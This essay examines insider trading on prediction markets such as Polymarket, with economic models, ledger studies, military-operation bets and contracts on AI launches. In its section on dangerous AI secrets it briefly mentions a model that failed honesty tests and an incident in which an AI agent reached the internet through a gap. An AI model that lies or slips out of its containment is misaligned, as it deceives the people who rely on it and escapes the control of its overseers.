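Arrests and dismissals show that some people have used secret information to bet, but not how many. Because Polymarket's ledger is public, two research teams could search the whole platform for suspicious bets. In its latest count, one team attributes about 0.2% of trading volume to suspected insiders. The other team flagged bets that earned $143 million. These results conflict less than they appear to, though neither is much evidence about AI contracts in particular.

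### Why someone has to pay for information

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that a price cannot stay perfectly accurate. If it already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research, so people would stop doing it and the price would become less accurate. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough to repay the cost of research. On Polymarket, that money comes from people who bet for fun or on a hunch, whose losses Macey and Enriques describe as a subsidy for accurate prices.

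This is a good reason to let an analyst profit from a week spent reading a lab's published code, but a weaker reason to reward the lab's engineer, who learned the launch date in a meeting without effort or expense. The engineer needs a reward only for the risk of betting, which is mostly the risk of getting caught.

The economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model shows how much of an insider's private information reaches the price. In the model, one insider knows a contract's true value, v. Everyone else expects it to be p₀, with a standard deviation of s. Other traders place random orders, and their net total has a standard deviation of n contracts. A market maker sees only the total of the insider's and other traders' orders, and sets the price at the best estimate of v.

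Suppose each contract bought raises the price by λ. An insider who buys x contracts expects a profit of

x × (v − p₀ − λx)

This is largest when x = (v − p₀) / 2λ. At that point the insider's own buying has raised the price by λx, which is exactly half of v − p₀. A smaller order would leave money on the table, and a larger one would push the price up too far. The market maker has to break even on average, and this requires

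λ = s / 2n

The insider's order is therefore (n / s) × (v − p₀), and half of the private information enters the price.

Suppose traders expect a contract to be worth 50 cents, s is 10 cents and n is 1,000 contracts. An insider who knows the contract is worth 60 cents buys 1,000, which raises the price to 55 cents on average, and expects to make $50. If n doubles, the insider buys 2,000 contracts and expects to make $100, but the price still averages 55 cents. More careless trading therefore makes the secret more profitable without changing how much of it the public learns.

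The contract in Kyle's model can take any value, whereas an event contract ends at zero or $1. Real insiders can also trade more than once. In the version of the model with many rounds of trading, the insider trades gradually, and the price reflects nearly all of the secret by the end. An employee with $3,000 may run out of money long before then. Still, *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) tested the model on real prediction markets and reported strong evidence for it. The study also notes that markets have a practical advantage over other ways of pooling forecasts, because the operator doesn't have to know who has the information.

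### The case for letting insiders bet

In his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*, the law professor Henry Manne defended insider trading in company shares. He argued that most people on the other side of an insider's trade would have traded anyway, and that they get a better price because the insider is trading. On a prediction market, for example, someone who has already decided to sell Yes shares might get 30 cents instead of 20 because an insider has started buying. Manne also thought that trading profits were a good way to pay the people who create a company's success.

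The first argument works less well for event contracts. People sell shares to buy a house or pay for retirement, but nobody needs to sell a contract on an AI launch. More of the sellers are therefore people who made a bad bet because the price rose. As for pay, Macey and Enriques cite the law professor Stephen Bainbridge's objection that an insider's profits are not reliably related to what the insider contributed. At a lab, the person who formats the press release could earn as much from betting on a launch date as the researcher who built the model. An executive could also profit from betting on a failed safety test, and would then have a reason to delay announcing it.

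Robin Hanson, the economist whose formula Ford and Firm X used in their internal markets, said of insiders, "You want them trading" (Roytburg 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*). Hanson argues that markets exist to inform decisions and that accurate prices do this best. Hanson accepts that organizations may use contracts to protect their secrets, and doesn't dispute that a soldier's bet on an upcoming mission is dangerous. But society lets journalists look for secrets, and Hanson sees no principled reason to treat prediction markets differently. By the same logic, Hanson argues, a law that bans government employees from betting should also ban them from talking to reporters.

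That test is less favorable to insiders at AI labs than it may seem. Labs commonly forbid their staff to give confidential information to reporters, so by Hanson's logic they can also forbid bets based on it. His view that prices should inform decisions also gives little support to bets made in the last two days before a launch, because hardly anyone can still act on the news by then.

Hanson tells people who worry about losing to insiders to think of a poker table, where a player who can't tell who the fool is should leave.

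### How insiders can drive other traders away

If every amateur took that advice, insiders would have nobody left to bet against. Before that happened, market makers would widen their spreads to protect themselves from losses to insiders. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) traces this explanation of the spread to a 1971 article published under the name Walter Bagehot. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom later showed that there would still be a spread even if a market maker's only cost were losses to better-informed traders.

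A simple version of their model has a contract with a 50% chance of paying out. A share m of traders know the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. Someone who buys Yes is a little more likely than average to be an insider with good news, so the market maker must charge more than 50 cents to break even:

selling price = (1 + m) / 2

buying price = (1 − m) / 2

The spread equals m, the share of traders who know the answer. If that share is one in ten, the market maker sells Yes at 55 cents and buys it at 45. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) reaches a similar result from more general assumptions, finding that the part of the spread that covers losses to informed traders grows in proportion to their share.

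Insiders who are certain of the outcome will pay 55 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if they are right, but an analyst who has worked out that the true chance is 53% will not. Insiders can therefore make a price more accurate in the last days before a launch but less accurate in the preceding months, because they make careful research unprofitable.

The strength of this effect in practice is less clear. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* found that betting prices became less accurate when fewer casual bettors took part. But in the simulations of *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers generally did better as the market became better informed. They did worst when a small informed group traded in an otherwise uninformed market, which is a fair description of an AI launch. Even so, Bartlett and O'Hara's study of Kalshi found that market makers still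 earned money on contracts about a single company or person, so insiders had not driven them away.

Macey and Enriques would leave the problem to the platforms, since a bettor who quits in disgust loses only some entertainment. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts also says that platforms have an interest in dealing with insiders, because ordinary customers will avoid a platform known for them. He would still require platforms to watch for insiders, and would hold a platform liable if it knowingly ignored one.

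### Who makes the prices accurate

Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung tried to find out who makes Polymarket's prices accurate. They examined 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the April version of their study in detail.

Skill is hard to tell from luck, so the researchers simulated each account's history 10,000 times, keeping the same events, prices, amounts and times. For each event, they chose at random whether the account had bought or sold. They called an account skilled if its real profit was higher than in at least 95% of the simulations.

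About 3% of accounts (54,477) passed. Up to 5% of accounts with no skill could pass by chance, so a single pass is weak evidence of skill. When the researchers divided the events at random into two sets, 44% of the accounts that passed on one set also passed on the other, which is more convincing. In studies of mutual fund managers, only about 10% of those rated skilled kept that status.

Skilled accounts and market makers made up under 3.5% of accounts but took just over 30% of the winnings. Nearly all the rest went to the 29% of accounts that had simply been lucky. The remaining two-thirds lost money. The skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next price change and the final outcome, while the crowd's trades contained almost no information.

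Macey and Enriques conclude that skilled outsiders, not insiders, make the prices accurate. The skilled accounts traded in an average of 78 markets each, and hardly anyone has inside information on 78 different questions. But the test measures only whether an account keeps winning. As Nechepurenko notes, both a basketball fan who reads injury news quickly and an official who repeatedly trades on classified information could pass it.

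An insider who has bet on only a single event can't pass the test, because the account has just two possible histories, the real one and its opposite, and about half of the simulations match its profit no matter how large that was. Even an account that has never lost needs at least five events to pass, because the chance of guessing four coin tosses correctly is one in 16, or about 6%. Finding insiders therefore required a different method.

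### From 1,950 suspects to 967

In April 2026 the researchers flagged an account as a suspected insider if someone had opened it in the week before an event, traded at least $1,000 on that event alone, made at least $1,000 and never traded again. They flagged 1,950 accounts. The average profit was about $15,000, but half the accounts made less than $2,800.

Many of these accounts, like the wallets that bet on OpenAI, may have had innocent owners. Some may have joined for the 2024 presidential election, won their bets and then lost interest. Others may open a new account for each event, for privacy or to collect promotional rewards. Nechepurenko points out that nobody has measured how many of the flagged accounts belonged to insiders.

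The rule would probably also have missed the Google engineer in the Year in Search case, because he allegedly used an account he already had. Other insiders could have escaped it by also placing one small bet on something else.

By June the researchers had changed their criteria. According to Macey and Enriques, they now looked for implausibly strong records in markets prone to insider trading, suspicious timing, and trades that showed little concern for the price. They identified 967 accounts, which were active in 6% of markets and accounted for about 0.2% of trading volume and 1.3% of profits. The count fell because the definition changed, so the drop isn't evidence that insiders became rarer.

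The new criteria may still miss people who know only one secret. If there were as many markets as in April, 6% of them is about 12,600, and the flagged accounts must have traded in an average of 13 of those. Someone with one secret could do that, since a single event can have a dozen contracts, but many of these accounts were probably more active than an employee who bets once on a launch date.

Wash trading, in which people rapidly buy and sell the same contracts to inflate activity, has little effect on the result. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports an estimate that it made up an average of 25% of Polymarket's trading. Removing that volume would raise the suspected insiders' share from 0.2% to less than 0.3%.

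It is harder to tell how much suspected insiders contribute to accuracy. In the April version, according to crypto.news, their trades moved prices seven to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders' did, but those trades were concentrated in too few events to explain the platform's accuracy. Their trades also predicted final outcomes, which isn't surprising because the rule flagged only accounts that had made at least $1,000. But a larger volume of suspected insider trading did not make prices significantly more accurate. Polymarket as a whole seems to be accurate without insiders, though a few of its contracts may depend on them.

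### The $143 million

Mitts and Ofir examined individual bets instead of whole accounts. They searched about 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026 and scored each wallet's position in each market on five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets;
- its size compared with the same wallet's other bets;
- its profit;
- how soon before the event the trader placed it;
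- how consistently the wallet bet on one side.

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. In their March summary, they reported that these positions had made about $143 million and called this "almost certainly a lower bound". Their method counted only purchases, ignored positions under $500 and couldn't detect insiders who kept their bets small.

That argument is unsound because some flagged positions did not belong to insiders, and the profits on those positions could easily exceed the profits of insiders who were not flagged. Most of the 20 most suspicious trades concerned the 2024 election, according to Coinlive, and no insider knew how millions of people would vote. In the Columbia interview, Mitts said that some traders had built county-by-county models of that election, and that the study counts such private analysis as nonpublic information. Macey and Enriques report that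 by August, Mitts and Ofir had said the total was neither a measure nor a demonstrated lower bound of insiders' profits.

The August version also makes the flagged bets' success much less striking. In March, Mitts and Ofir reported that 69.9% of the flagged positions won, more than 60 standard deviations above chance. But a trader who pays 90 cents for a contract should win about 90% of the time without any inside information. A fairer test compares the results with the prices the traders paid.

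Of the flagged positions that had resolved, 75.03% were on the winning side, compared with the 74.35% implied by their prices. That is only about 1,350 extra winners among 197,705 positions. (The 69.9% figure instead counts positions that made money.) Other win rates for flagged bets also need to be compared with prices. Dubach says in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that roughly 85% of flagged trades won, but this would be unremarkable if the traders had paid 85 cents.

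The average combines very different results for the most suspicious positions and the rest. The two groups with the highest scores made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the two with the lowest scores made $52.8 million less. This suggests that someone in the top groups knew something, but some of their success is built into the method. Profit is one of the five signals, so winning raises a bet's score. A score based only on size, timing and direction would be a cleaner test because it would not use the result to identify suspicious positions.

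A high score also does not reliably identify insiders. One account's gains closely match those that Israeli authorities attribute to a person charged with trading on military secrets, yet the account's most suspicious trade ranked only 3,662nd.

### How the two studies fit together

| | Gómez-Cram and colleagues, April | Gómez-Cram and colleagues, June | Mitts and Ofir |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they flagged | New accounts that won on one event and stopped | Accounts with implausible records, suspicious timing and little concern for price | Positions with high scores on five signals |
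| Number flagged | 1,950 accounts | 967 accounts | 210,718 positions |
| Their profits | About $29 million | 1.3% of all profits | $143 million |

The two teams disagree more about whom to include than about the facts. Mitts and Ofir used broad criteria that group skilled analysts, rich gamblers and insiders together. Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for a small group whose behavior resembles that of known suspects, and put skilled traders in a separate category. Both results are compatible with many traders on the platform knowing more than the crowd and relatively few of them having misused confidential information.

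Neither team could see who owned the accounts or what the owners had promised their employers. The true number of insiders could be below 967 if many suspects were innocent, or well above it if most insiders use old accounts and place modest bets.

### What the averages hide about AI launches

Both studies mostly cover subjects other than AI. In the data that Gómez-Cram and colleagues used, sport, politics and cryptocurrency made up about 90% of trading volume. Technology, culture, economics and finance made up the rest. No insider knows the future price of Bitcoin or the result of a national election, so these contracts lower the average.

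The effect could be large. As an invented example, suppose AI contracts made up 0.5% of Polymarket's volume but 5% of suspected insiders' trading. Those insiders would then account for 2% of the trading in AI contracts, ten times their share across the whole platform. If most of them bet in the last two days, their share in those days would be higher still.

The 6% figure for markets depends just as much on what it includes. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) sorted 911,237 Polymarket markets by subject. About 15% concerned military action, regulatory decisions or corporate disclosures, where inside information is most plausible. Corporate disclosures alone made up only 2%. If all the suspected insider activity took place in that 15%, it would affect about two in five of those markets. The 6% and 15% figures come from different samples, so this is only a rough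 upper estimate.

Neither ledger study has a published figure for the share of insiders in technology contracts. The nearest substitute is the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), which looked at bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of these long shots won, compared with 25% in politics. Only culture had a higher rate than politics, so technology's rate must have been below 25%.

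That is only mildly reassuring. Long shots can win often without insiders if the crowd misjudges a public event, as many people did with Donald Trump's victory in 2024. Looking only at long shots can also miss most of an insider's money. It would have missed all five bets described in the Google case, because the four large ones cost 56 cents or more per contract and the cheaper one was too small, at $381.

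The nonprofit's reasoning about who decides an outcome is more useful for AI. The nonprofit considers the risk highest when an institution decides, because many people help prepare the decision and learn of it early. Long shots won 27.6% of the time on political questions decided by institutions, compared with 14.7% on those decided personally by one politician. But they also won 23.5% of the time on questions decided by the public, such as elections, so the win rate alone does not distinguish the groups well.

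A model launch is a typical institutional decision. If 500 people know the date and one in a thousand would bet on it, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of them will. A lab with 12 such launches a year could expect about six insider bets. These numbers are invented too, but they show how insider betting can be common in launch contracts even when very few staff would do it.

Release contracts are also deadline contracts, which insiders seem to prefer. Nechepurenko reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved deadline contracts, though the sample covers only 32 markets from eight episodes, and more than half of the markets concerned Iran or Venezuela. One likely attraction is that contracts on narrow periods cost less, so a correct bet earns more. In a sample of contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that those for a particular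 day cost 10 cents on average, while those for a period longer than a week cost 43 cents. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would make $9,000 on the exact day but only about $1,300 on the longer period. If an exchange asked which quarter a model would launch in, instead of which week, insiders would have much less to gain and most of the public would get nearly as much information.

Contracts on company earnings are probably the closest category that researchers have studied, since people inside the company know the answer first, as with a launch. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines contracts that pay if a company's earnings exceed analysts' average forecast. A day before the announcement, the markets were right 78% of the time and analysts 62%, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street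 analysts?*. But large US companies typically beat the average forecast about three-quarters of the time, so someone who always bet that they would might do almost as well as the markets.

Earnings also differ from AI launches in that companies report them on a fixed schedule and outsiders can study years of accounts. An insider who knows the figures can make far more money trading the company's shares than on a prediction market, although the legal risk is greater. An AI lab often has no publicly traded shares, so a prediction market may be the only place where an insider can trade directly on its launch date.

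For the same reasons, skilled outsiders probably contribute less to launch contracts than to sport or elections. They can read leaks, study a lab's habits and correct inconsistent prices, which the prices for Astra suggest has some value. But they can't work out from public data that an executive has just moved a launch from Tuesday to Thursday, so a very accurate price in the final days is more likely to come from a leak or an insider. On a longer-term question, such as whether any model will pass a hard test by the end of next year, outsiders have plenty to analyze and no single employee knows the answer.

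Polymarket's ledger is public, so researchers could replace much of this guesswork with data. They could apply the June criteria to AI contracts alone and count the suspicious accounts that traded before each launch. They would also need to count similar accounts that lost.

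## Bets on secret military operations and what prices reveal

A trade can reveal a secret even if the trader tells nobody. The best-documented examples are bets on US military operations in Venezuela and Iran. Other traders seem to have copied some of the bets on Iran before the attacks began, but there is no public evidence that a foreign military acted on any of these bets.

### The soldier and the Maduro raid

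Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas. Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's special forces, had allegedly been helping to plan the raid since about 8 December. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and bet, among other things, that US forces would enter Venezuela and that Maduro would lose power by the end of January. ABC News, citing the indictment, reports that he spent about $33,934 on 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January and made a profit of about $409,881.

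The account placed its last bet at 9:58 pm Eastern time on 2 January, when a contract on Maduro's removal cost about 8 cents, according to Wealth Professional's *A trader’s US$410,000 Maduro bet win puts prediction markets on insider-trading watch*. President Trump gave the go-ahead at 10:46 pm, and the first explosions followed at about 1 am. The bettor therefore couldn't have been certain that the raid would happen that night, but could have known that it was much likelier than the price implied. Anyone who relied on the price had almost no warning. Kalshi's price was no better, implying a 7% chance that Maduro would leave office before February (Fortune, 2026).

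The list of trades revealed more than the price. An account about a week old had become the largest holder of Yes contracts on Maduro's removal, and anyone could have seen this on the public ledger. But Tyson Brody, the political researcher who drew attention to the account, noticed it only after the raid (Schwartz, 2026, *An anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 betting on Maduro’s downfall*).

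Three days after the raid, Van Dyke allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email. Prosecutors charged him in April with commodities fraud, wire fraud and other offenses, and he pleaded not guilty. The judge refused to dismiss the case but deferred to trial the question of whether the contracts are swaps, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). Jury selection began on 7 December. His lawyers plan to argue that few people regarded such bets by military personnel as illegal or improper.

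They have also argued that the bets had no victim. At an October hearing, one of them asked, "Who does he pay restitution to?" (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). A University of Pennsylvania scholar asked a similar question in January: how would trading on advance warning of the raid harm the government (Allyn, 2026)? The people who sold at 8 cents did lose 92 cents a contract. The harm to the government was the risk that someone in Caracas would notice the bets and move Maduro or prepare an ambush.

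Van Dyke had promised never to reveal secrets "by writing, words, conduct, or otherwise". A bet on a public ledger arguably reveals a secret by conduct. An AI lab could use the same wording to close the loophole for such bets in its agreements with outside testers.

### Bets before the strikes on Iran

In June 2025, about ten hours before US aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, an account called Skoobidoobnj began betting that the US would attack before midnight. The account staked nearly $9,000 at odds of about one in ten and won over $100,000, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*. A new account called 0xoracle placed its last bet on the attack an hour beforehand, but bet on the destruction of the Fordow nuclear site only after the bombs had fallen. That timing would fit someone who knew about the plan but not the result, or someone who was following the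 news.

US and Israeli forces attacked Iran again at 06:15 UTC on 28 February 2026. In the hours before, six newly created wallets bought Yes contracts for as little as ten cents and made about $1.2 million, according to *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026). One of them, Magamyman, staked $87,000 about 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and ended up with more than $553,000, according to Quartz's *A Polymarket bet placed shortly before news of U.S. strikes on Iran*. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) found that between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, traders bet large sums on an imminent attack.

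Some of this money probably came from people without inside information. Traders staked $425.4 million on geopolitical questions that week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026), and with so many bets, a few new accounts were bound to time theirs well by luck. Repeated wins are harder to explain by luck. The analytics firm Bubblemaps linked nine accounts that made more than $2.4 million, almost all of it on US military operations. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) put their win rate at 98%.

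Israeli prosecutors have indicted a reservist who allegedly bet using military information. An account that appears to belong to one Israeli suspect ranks low in Mitts and Ofir's list, which suggests that observers can easily miss a real leak.

### Did anyone read the bets in time?

The best evidence comes from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), which sorted 12,355 wallets that had made large bets on unlikely outcomes. It identified 152 as the most likely to have traded on military secrets. According to Gillison's *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (2026), these wallets made $8 million and won an average of 97.2% of the time. The win rate is high partly because the researchers used success as one criterion for picking the wallets. Their filter also missed Van Dyke, because he built up his position too slowly.

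Some traders apparently reacted to the suspicious bets before the attacks. Hours before the June 2025 strikes, one of the suspicious wallets bet on US military action in Iran. A bot then put $200,000 on the same outcome, and another big trader put in $100,000. Before the February strikes, similar bets seemed to set off a flurry of long-shot bets by bots and big traders. The later traders may have been copying the earlier bets or reacting to the same news.

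The Collective argues that if speculators can spot and copy these bets in real time, so can militaries and intelligence agencies. That seems right, since reading the ledger takes little skill and no spying. Szakonyi, the Collective's co-founder, said it would be "naive" to think foreign intelligence agencies weren't monitoring the markets. But nobody has pointed to a government that changed its plans because of a bet. Maduro was still at his compound when US forces arrived, so his guards either missed the signal or did too little about it.

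### What one bet tells an observer

An observer can work out how seriously to take a bet with Bayes' rule:

odds after the bet = odds before the bet × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a particular bet if an operation is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if none is. Suppose a contract on a military operation this month trades at 8 cents, so the odds are 8 to 92, and then someone uses a new wallet to bet $30,000 on Yes. If such a bet appears 40% of the time when an operation is coming and 5% of the time when it isn't (both figures are invented), the ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 64 to 92, which raises the probability from 8% to 41%.

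The same calculation for 1,000 similar contracts shows the false alarms:

| | Operation | No operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bet from a new wallet | 32 | 46 | 78 |
| No such bet | 48 | 874 | 922 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

More than half of the 78 alarms are false, and 48 of the 80 operations happen without an alarm. Seeing no bet lowers the probability of an operation only from 8% to about 5%, so it is weak evidence that nobody is hiding anything.

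Real bets suggest that a ratio of 8 is possible but perhaps high. In *Profiting from War*, the Collective found that more than half of large military bets priced at 35 cents or less won. If the prices were otherwise about right, the ratio was at least 1.9. If the bets also cost 15 cents on average, it was at least 5.7. A large minority of these bets lost, and each loss would have been a false alarm.

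A second large bet from an independent, well-informed bettor would raise the probability in the example to 85%. A bet from the same person using another wallet, or from a bot copying the first bet, would add no information. Observers often can't tell these cases apart. In June 2025, someone who mistook the bot and the big trader for two more insiders would have been far too confident. A government could also place decoy bets to create false alarms, since $30,000 is very little for a military to spend on deception.

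Learning the date is also harder than learning that something is coming. If the 8% chance is spread evenly over 30 nights, the chance for any one night is under 0.3%, and a likelihood ratio of 8 raises it to only about 2%. That is far too low to justify starting a war. But a weak signal is still dangerous when the person reading it can respond easily, and a 2% chance of a raid may be enough for a president to sleep in a different house.

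### A leakage score that rarely works

Nechepurenko tried to measure how much of a secret reaches the price before the public hears the news. The Information Leakage Score is

score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

A contract's final value is $1 or zero. If it opens at 20 cents, stands at 60 cents just before the news and then pays $1, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, because half of the price's total movement came before the news. The score makes sense only if the opening price is between 10 and 90 cents, the total movement is at least 5 cents, and choosing a slightly different moment for the news barely changes the result.

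Even a reliable high score wouldn't prove that insiders were trading, because rumors and good analysis also move prices early. Insiders can also trade without producing a high score. The Maduro contract would probably score near zero or below, since its price was still about 8 cents three hours before the first explosions, yet prosecutors say that a planner of the raid was buying. The score also can't provide a warning, because nobody can calculate it until the contract has resolved.

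Nechepurenko later tried the score on 12,708 Polymarket contracts about military action, regulation and corporate disclosures. Only 88 of them produced a score, and 12 of those scores were robust to small changes in the time assigned to the news. Of the 32 contracts from documented cases of suspected insider trading, only one produced a score. That contract, on US approval of Bitcoin funds, scored 0.012, or almost no leakage.

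Deadline contracts cause most of the trouble. When one resolves to No, the deadline has usually passed without any news to measure from. Nechepurenko therefore used only those that resolved to Yes, and compared the opening price with the price one minute before the public first saw the event.

But the price of a deadline contract normally falls as time runs out. Suppose a contract on a model's release by the end of the year opens at 50 cents and falls to 20 by October because nothing has happened. An insider buys, the price rises to 30, and the lab releases the model the next day. The score is (0.30 − 0.50)/0.50, or −0.4, as if the price had moved away from the truth. Nechepurenko's correction replaces the opening price in the numerator with the price that traders should have expected by then. If that was 20 cents, the score becomes 0.2. The correction moved the median for one group of regulatory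 decisions from −0.21 to −0.02, but left another group at −0.84.

The classification software failed on 14 of the 32 contracts because they depended on words such as "strike" or "custody", which don't point to a single moment. Such wording can also mislead people who know the secret. Days after the Maduro raid, Polymarket had still not paid out on whether the US would "invade" Venezuela, a contract with almost $11 million of trading, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The news dates were also unreliable. In a sample of 50 contracts, a second check agreed on the exact date only 57.8% of the time.

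AI contracts would cause the same difficulties. For example, the "news" of GPT-6 Astra's staggered launch could be the first announcement, the limited launch or the public rollout. Analysts who want to find leaks about AI would probably do better to study individual accounts.

### Which AI secrets are dangerous to reveal?

Rose (2026), in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, calls insider bets "ethically repulsive" but counts them among these markets' advantages over conventional forecasts. People who are about to make something happen know more about it than any pundit. Quartz asks whether the information that makes these markets useful can be separated from the information that makes them dangerous. For AI it can to some extent, because the danger depends on who can act on the secret and what they can do with it.

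The public has a strong claim to know some of what labs might prefer to hide. Knowing that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed tests of honesty would have helped customers who planned to rely on the model, without helping attackers. Once OpenAI had closed the gap that let an AI agent reach the internet, it had little security reason to keep quiet about the incident. An early hint about either would mainly have embarrassed the company.

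Secrets about weaknesses in other people's systems are different, because a price can show attackers where to look. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography, which they had reported to the US government. Suppose an exchange had listed a contract on whether a lab would publish an attack on one named encryption method by June, and the price had jumped from 3 to 15 cents. Attackers wouldn't learn how the attack worked, but they could focus on that method when they might otherwise have spent months on methods that have no flaw. A contract that covered any widely used method, without naming one, would give away much less.

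A contract on whether a lab will announce a powerful new hacking ability has a similar problem. If its price jumped, a rival lab or a hostile government could infer that the ability is within reach, long before the people who defend hospitals and power stations have had time to prepare.

Some secrets are dangerous to reveal at first but should later become public. If thieves have copied a model's weights, customers and regulators have good reason to know, but an early hint could attract more thieves before the lab fixes the vulnerability. The risk of revealing a failed safety test depends on the result. It is fairly safe to reveal that a model often lies, but not to reveal how to make a model already in use help with a weapon. A lab with an internal market can wait to publish its prices until it has fixed the problem, but a public exchange can't run a market while hiding its prices. If it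 suddenly suspended trading in a contract on stolen weights, the suspension would itself be a hint.

Exchanges can avoid part of the danger by refusing questions that name a specific system or unreleased ability. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective goes further and wants to ban the markets where secret information is most useful and profitable. That argument is persuasive for bets on imminent attacks, which can get soldiers killed (and may reward violence, a separate objection). It is much weaker for a contract on whether a lab will publish the safety report it promised.

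### Betting on a cover-up or blowing the whistle

Defenders of insider betting can say that a market pays people to expose what powerful organizations hide. An engineer who knows about a concealed accident may be afraid to approach a regulator or a journalist. A bet takes a few minutes, doesn't require the engineer to trust anyone, and could earn money instead of ending a career. People who are wrong lose their stake, which discourages false alarms.

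But a contract on a concealed accident usually pays only if the accident becomes public. Suppose it asks whether a lab will confirm a serious security breach by 31 December. An engineer who knows the breach happened, but sees only a 15% chance that the lab will admit it in time, shouldn't pay more than 15 cents for a Yes share that pays $1. If the cover-up works, the contract resolves to No and the engineer loses money even though the breach happened. The market therefore pays more for secrets that are about to come out anyway than for those a lab is hiding successfully.

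The engineer could get around this by placing a bet and then sending documents to a journalist. Some investors similarly bet against a company's shares and then publish evidence of fraud. The bet could pay for the investigation, and the public would get the evidence. But the engineer would want to buy quietly before telling anyone, which would delay the news, and trading on an employer's secrets could be misappropriation. In a market as small as Kalshi's on training pauses, the profit would also be too low for most engineers to risk their jobs.

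A whistleblower can hand over test results, messages and logs, and explain what they mean. Investigators can then check whether the accident happened, who knew about it and whether the danger is over. They can't learn any of this from a market price of 40%. A former lawyer at the CFTC, which regulates prediction markets, told Schwartz that most of the agency's leads come from whistleblowers.

The CFTC also pays whistleblowers, giving them 10 to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Informants earn these awards by providing evidence, so they don't need to take money from other traders. But someone must have broken the law, and failing a voluntary safety test may not be illegal. An award also can't undo the harm many whistleblowers suffer, such as losing a job or the trust of colleagues. A fund that rewarded evidence of hidden safety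 problems, whether or not they were illegal, would cover cases that the CFTC's program doesn't.

A suspicious bet can still give a regulator reason to ask questions. A regulator who sees a new wallet bet $30,000 on a breach at a lab could call the lab that afternoon. Even if most calls were false alarms, each would take little time or effort, and the lab would have to answer someone with the power to demand its records.

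## People who can decide the outcome of a bet

Some traders can decide the outcome they are betting on, so they don't need inside information. People once bet on which words would be said, and the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, settled the bets by reading the words out. George Santos, a former congressman, misled the public about whether he would attend a speech while he was betting on it. A lab's executives can also decide a launch date, and an engineer or a safety tester may have some influence over it.

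### A list of words and a missed speech

In October 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket had contracts on which words would come up on Coinbase's quarterly earnings call. At the end of the call, the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets and wanted to add "the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Trading in the contracts came to $80,933 on Kalshi and about $4,000 on Polymarket, according to DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was ‘Fun’ After Triggering Prediction Markets*. Bloomberg covered the episode under the headline *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). An executive who had bought Yes beforehand could have said the same words just as easily to win the bet.

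Santos did bet, on a Kalshi contract about whether he would attend the State of the Union, the president's annual address to Congress, on 24 February 2026. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes his trades. He started buying Yes on 12 February. On the 22nd he asked his followers on X whether he should wear a serious suit or a bedazzled one, the price of Yes jumped, and he sold everything at a profit. The next day he called his trip "a nightmare", and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting he would be there, and the price recovered. About 40 minutes after that, he began buying No. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching it on an airport television, and he sold his No contracts at a profit too.

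On 31 July 2026, the CFTC settled its first case of manipulation in a prediction market. Santos had to give up $17,569.98 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading on CFTC-registered exchanges for three years. The agency said he acted "willfully or, at the very least, recklessly", according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* (2026). Kalshi separately fined him $71,356 and banned him for life, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*.

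The CFTC's penalty would be a weak deterrent by itself. Someone who expects to make $17,500, but to forfeit it and pay another $17,500 if caught, comes out ahead on average if the chance of getting caught is below 50%. Adding Kalshi's fine would lower that threshold to about 17%.

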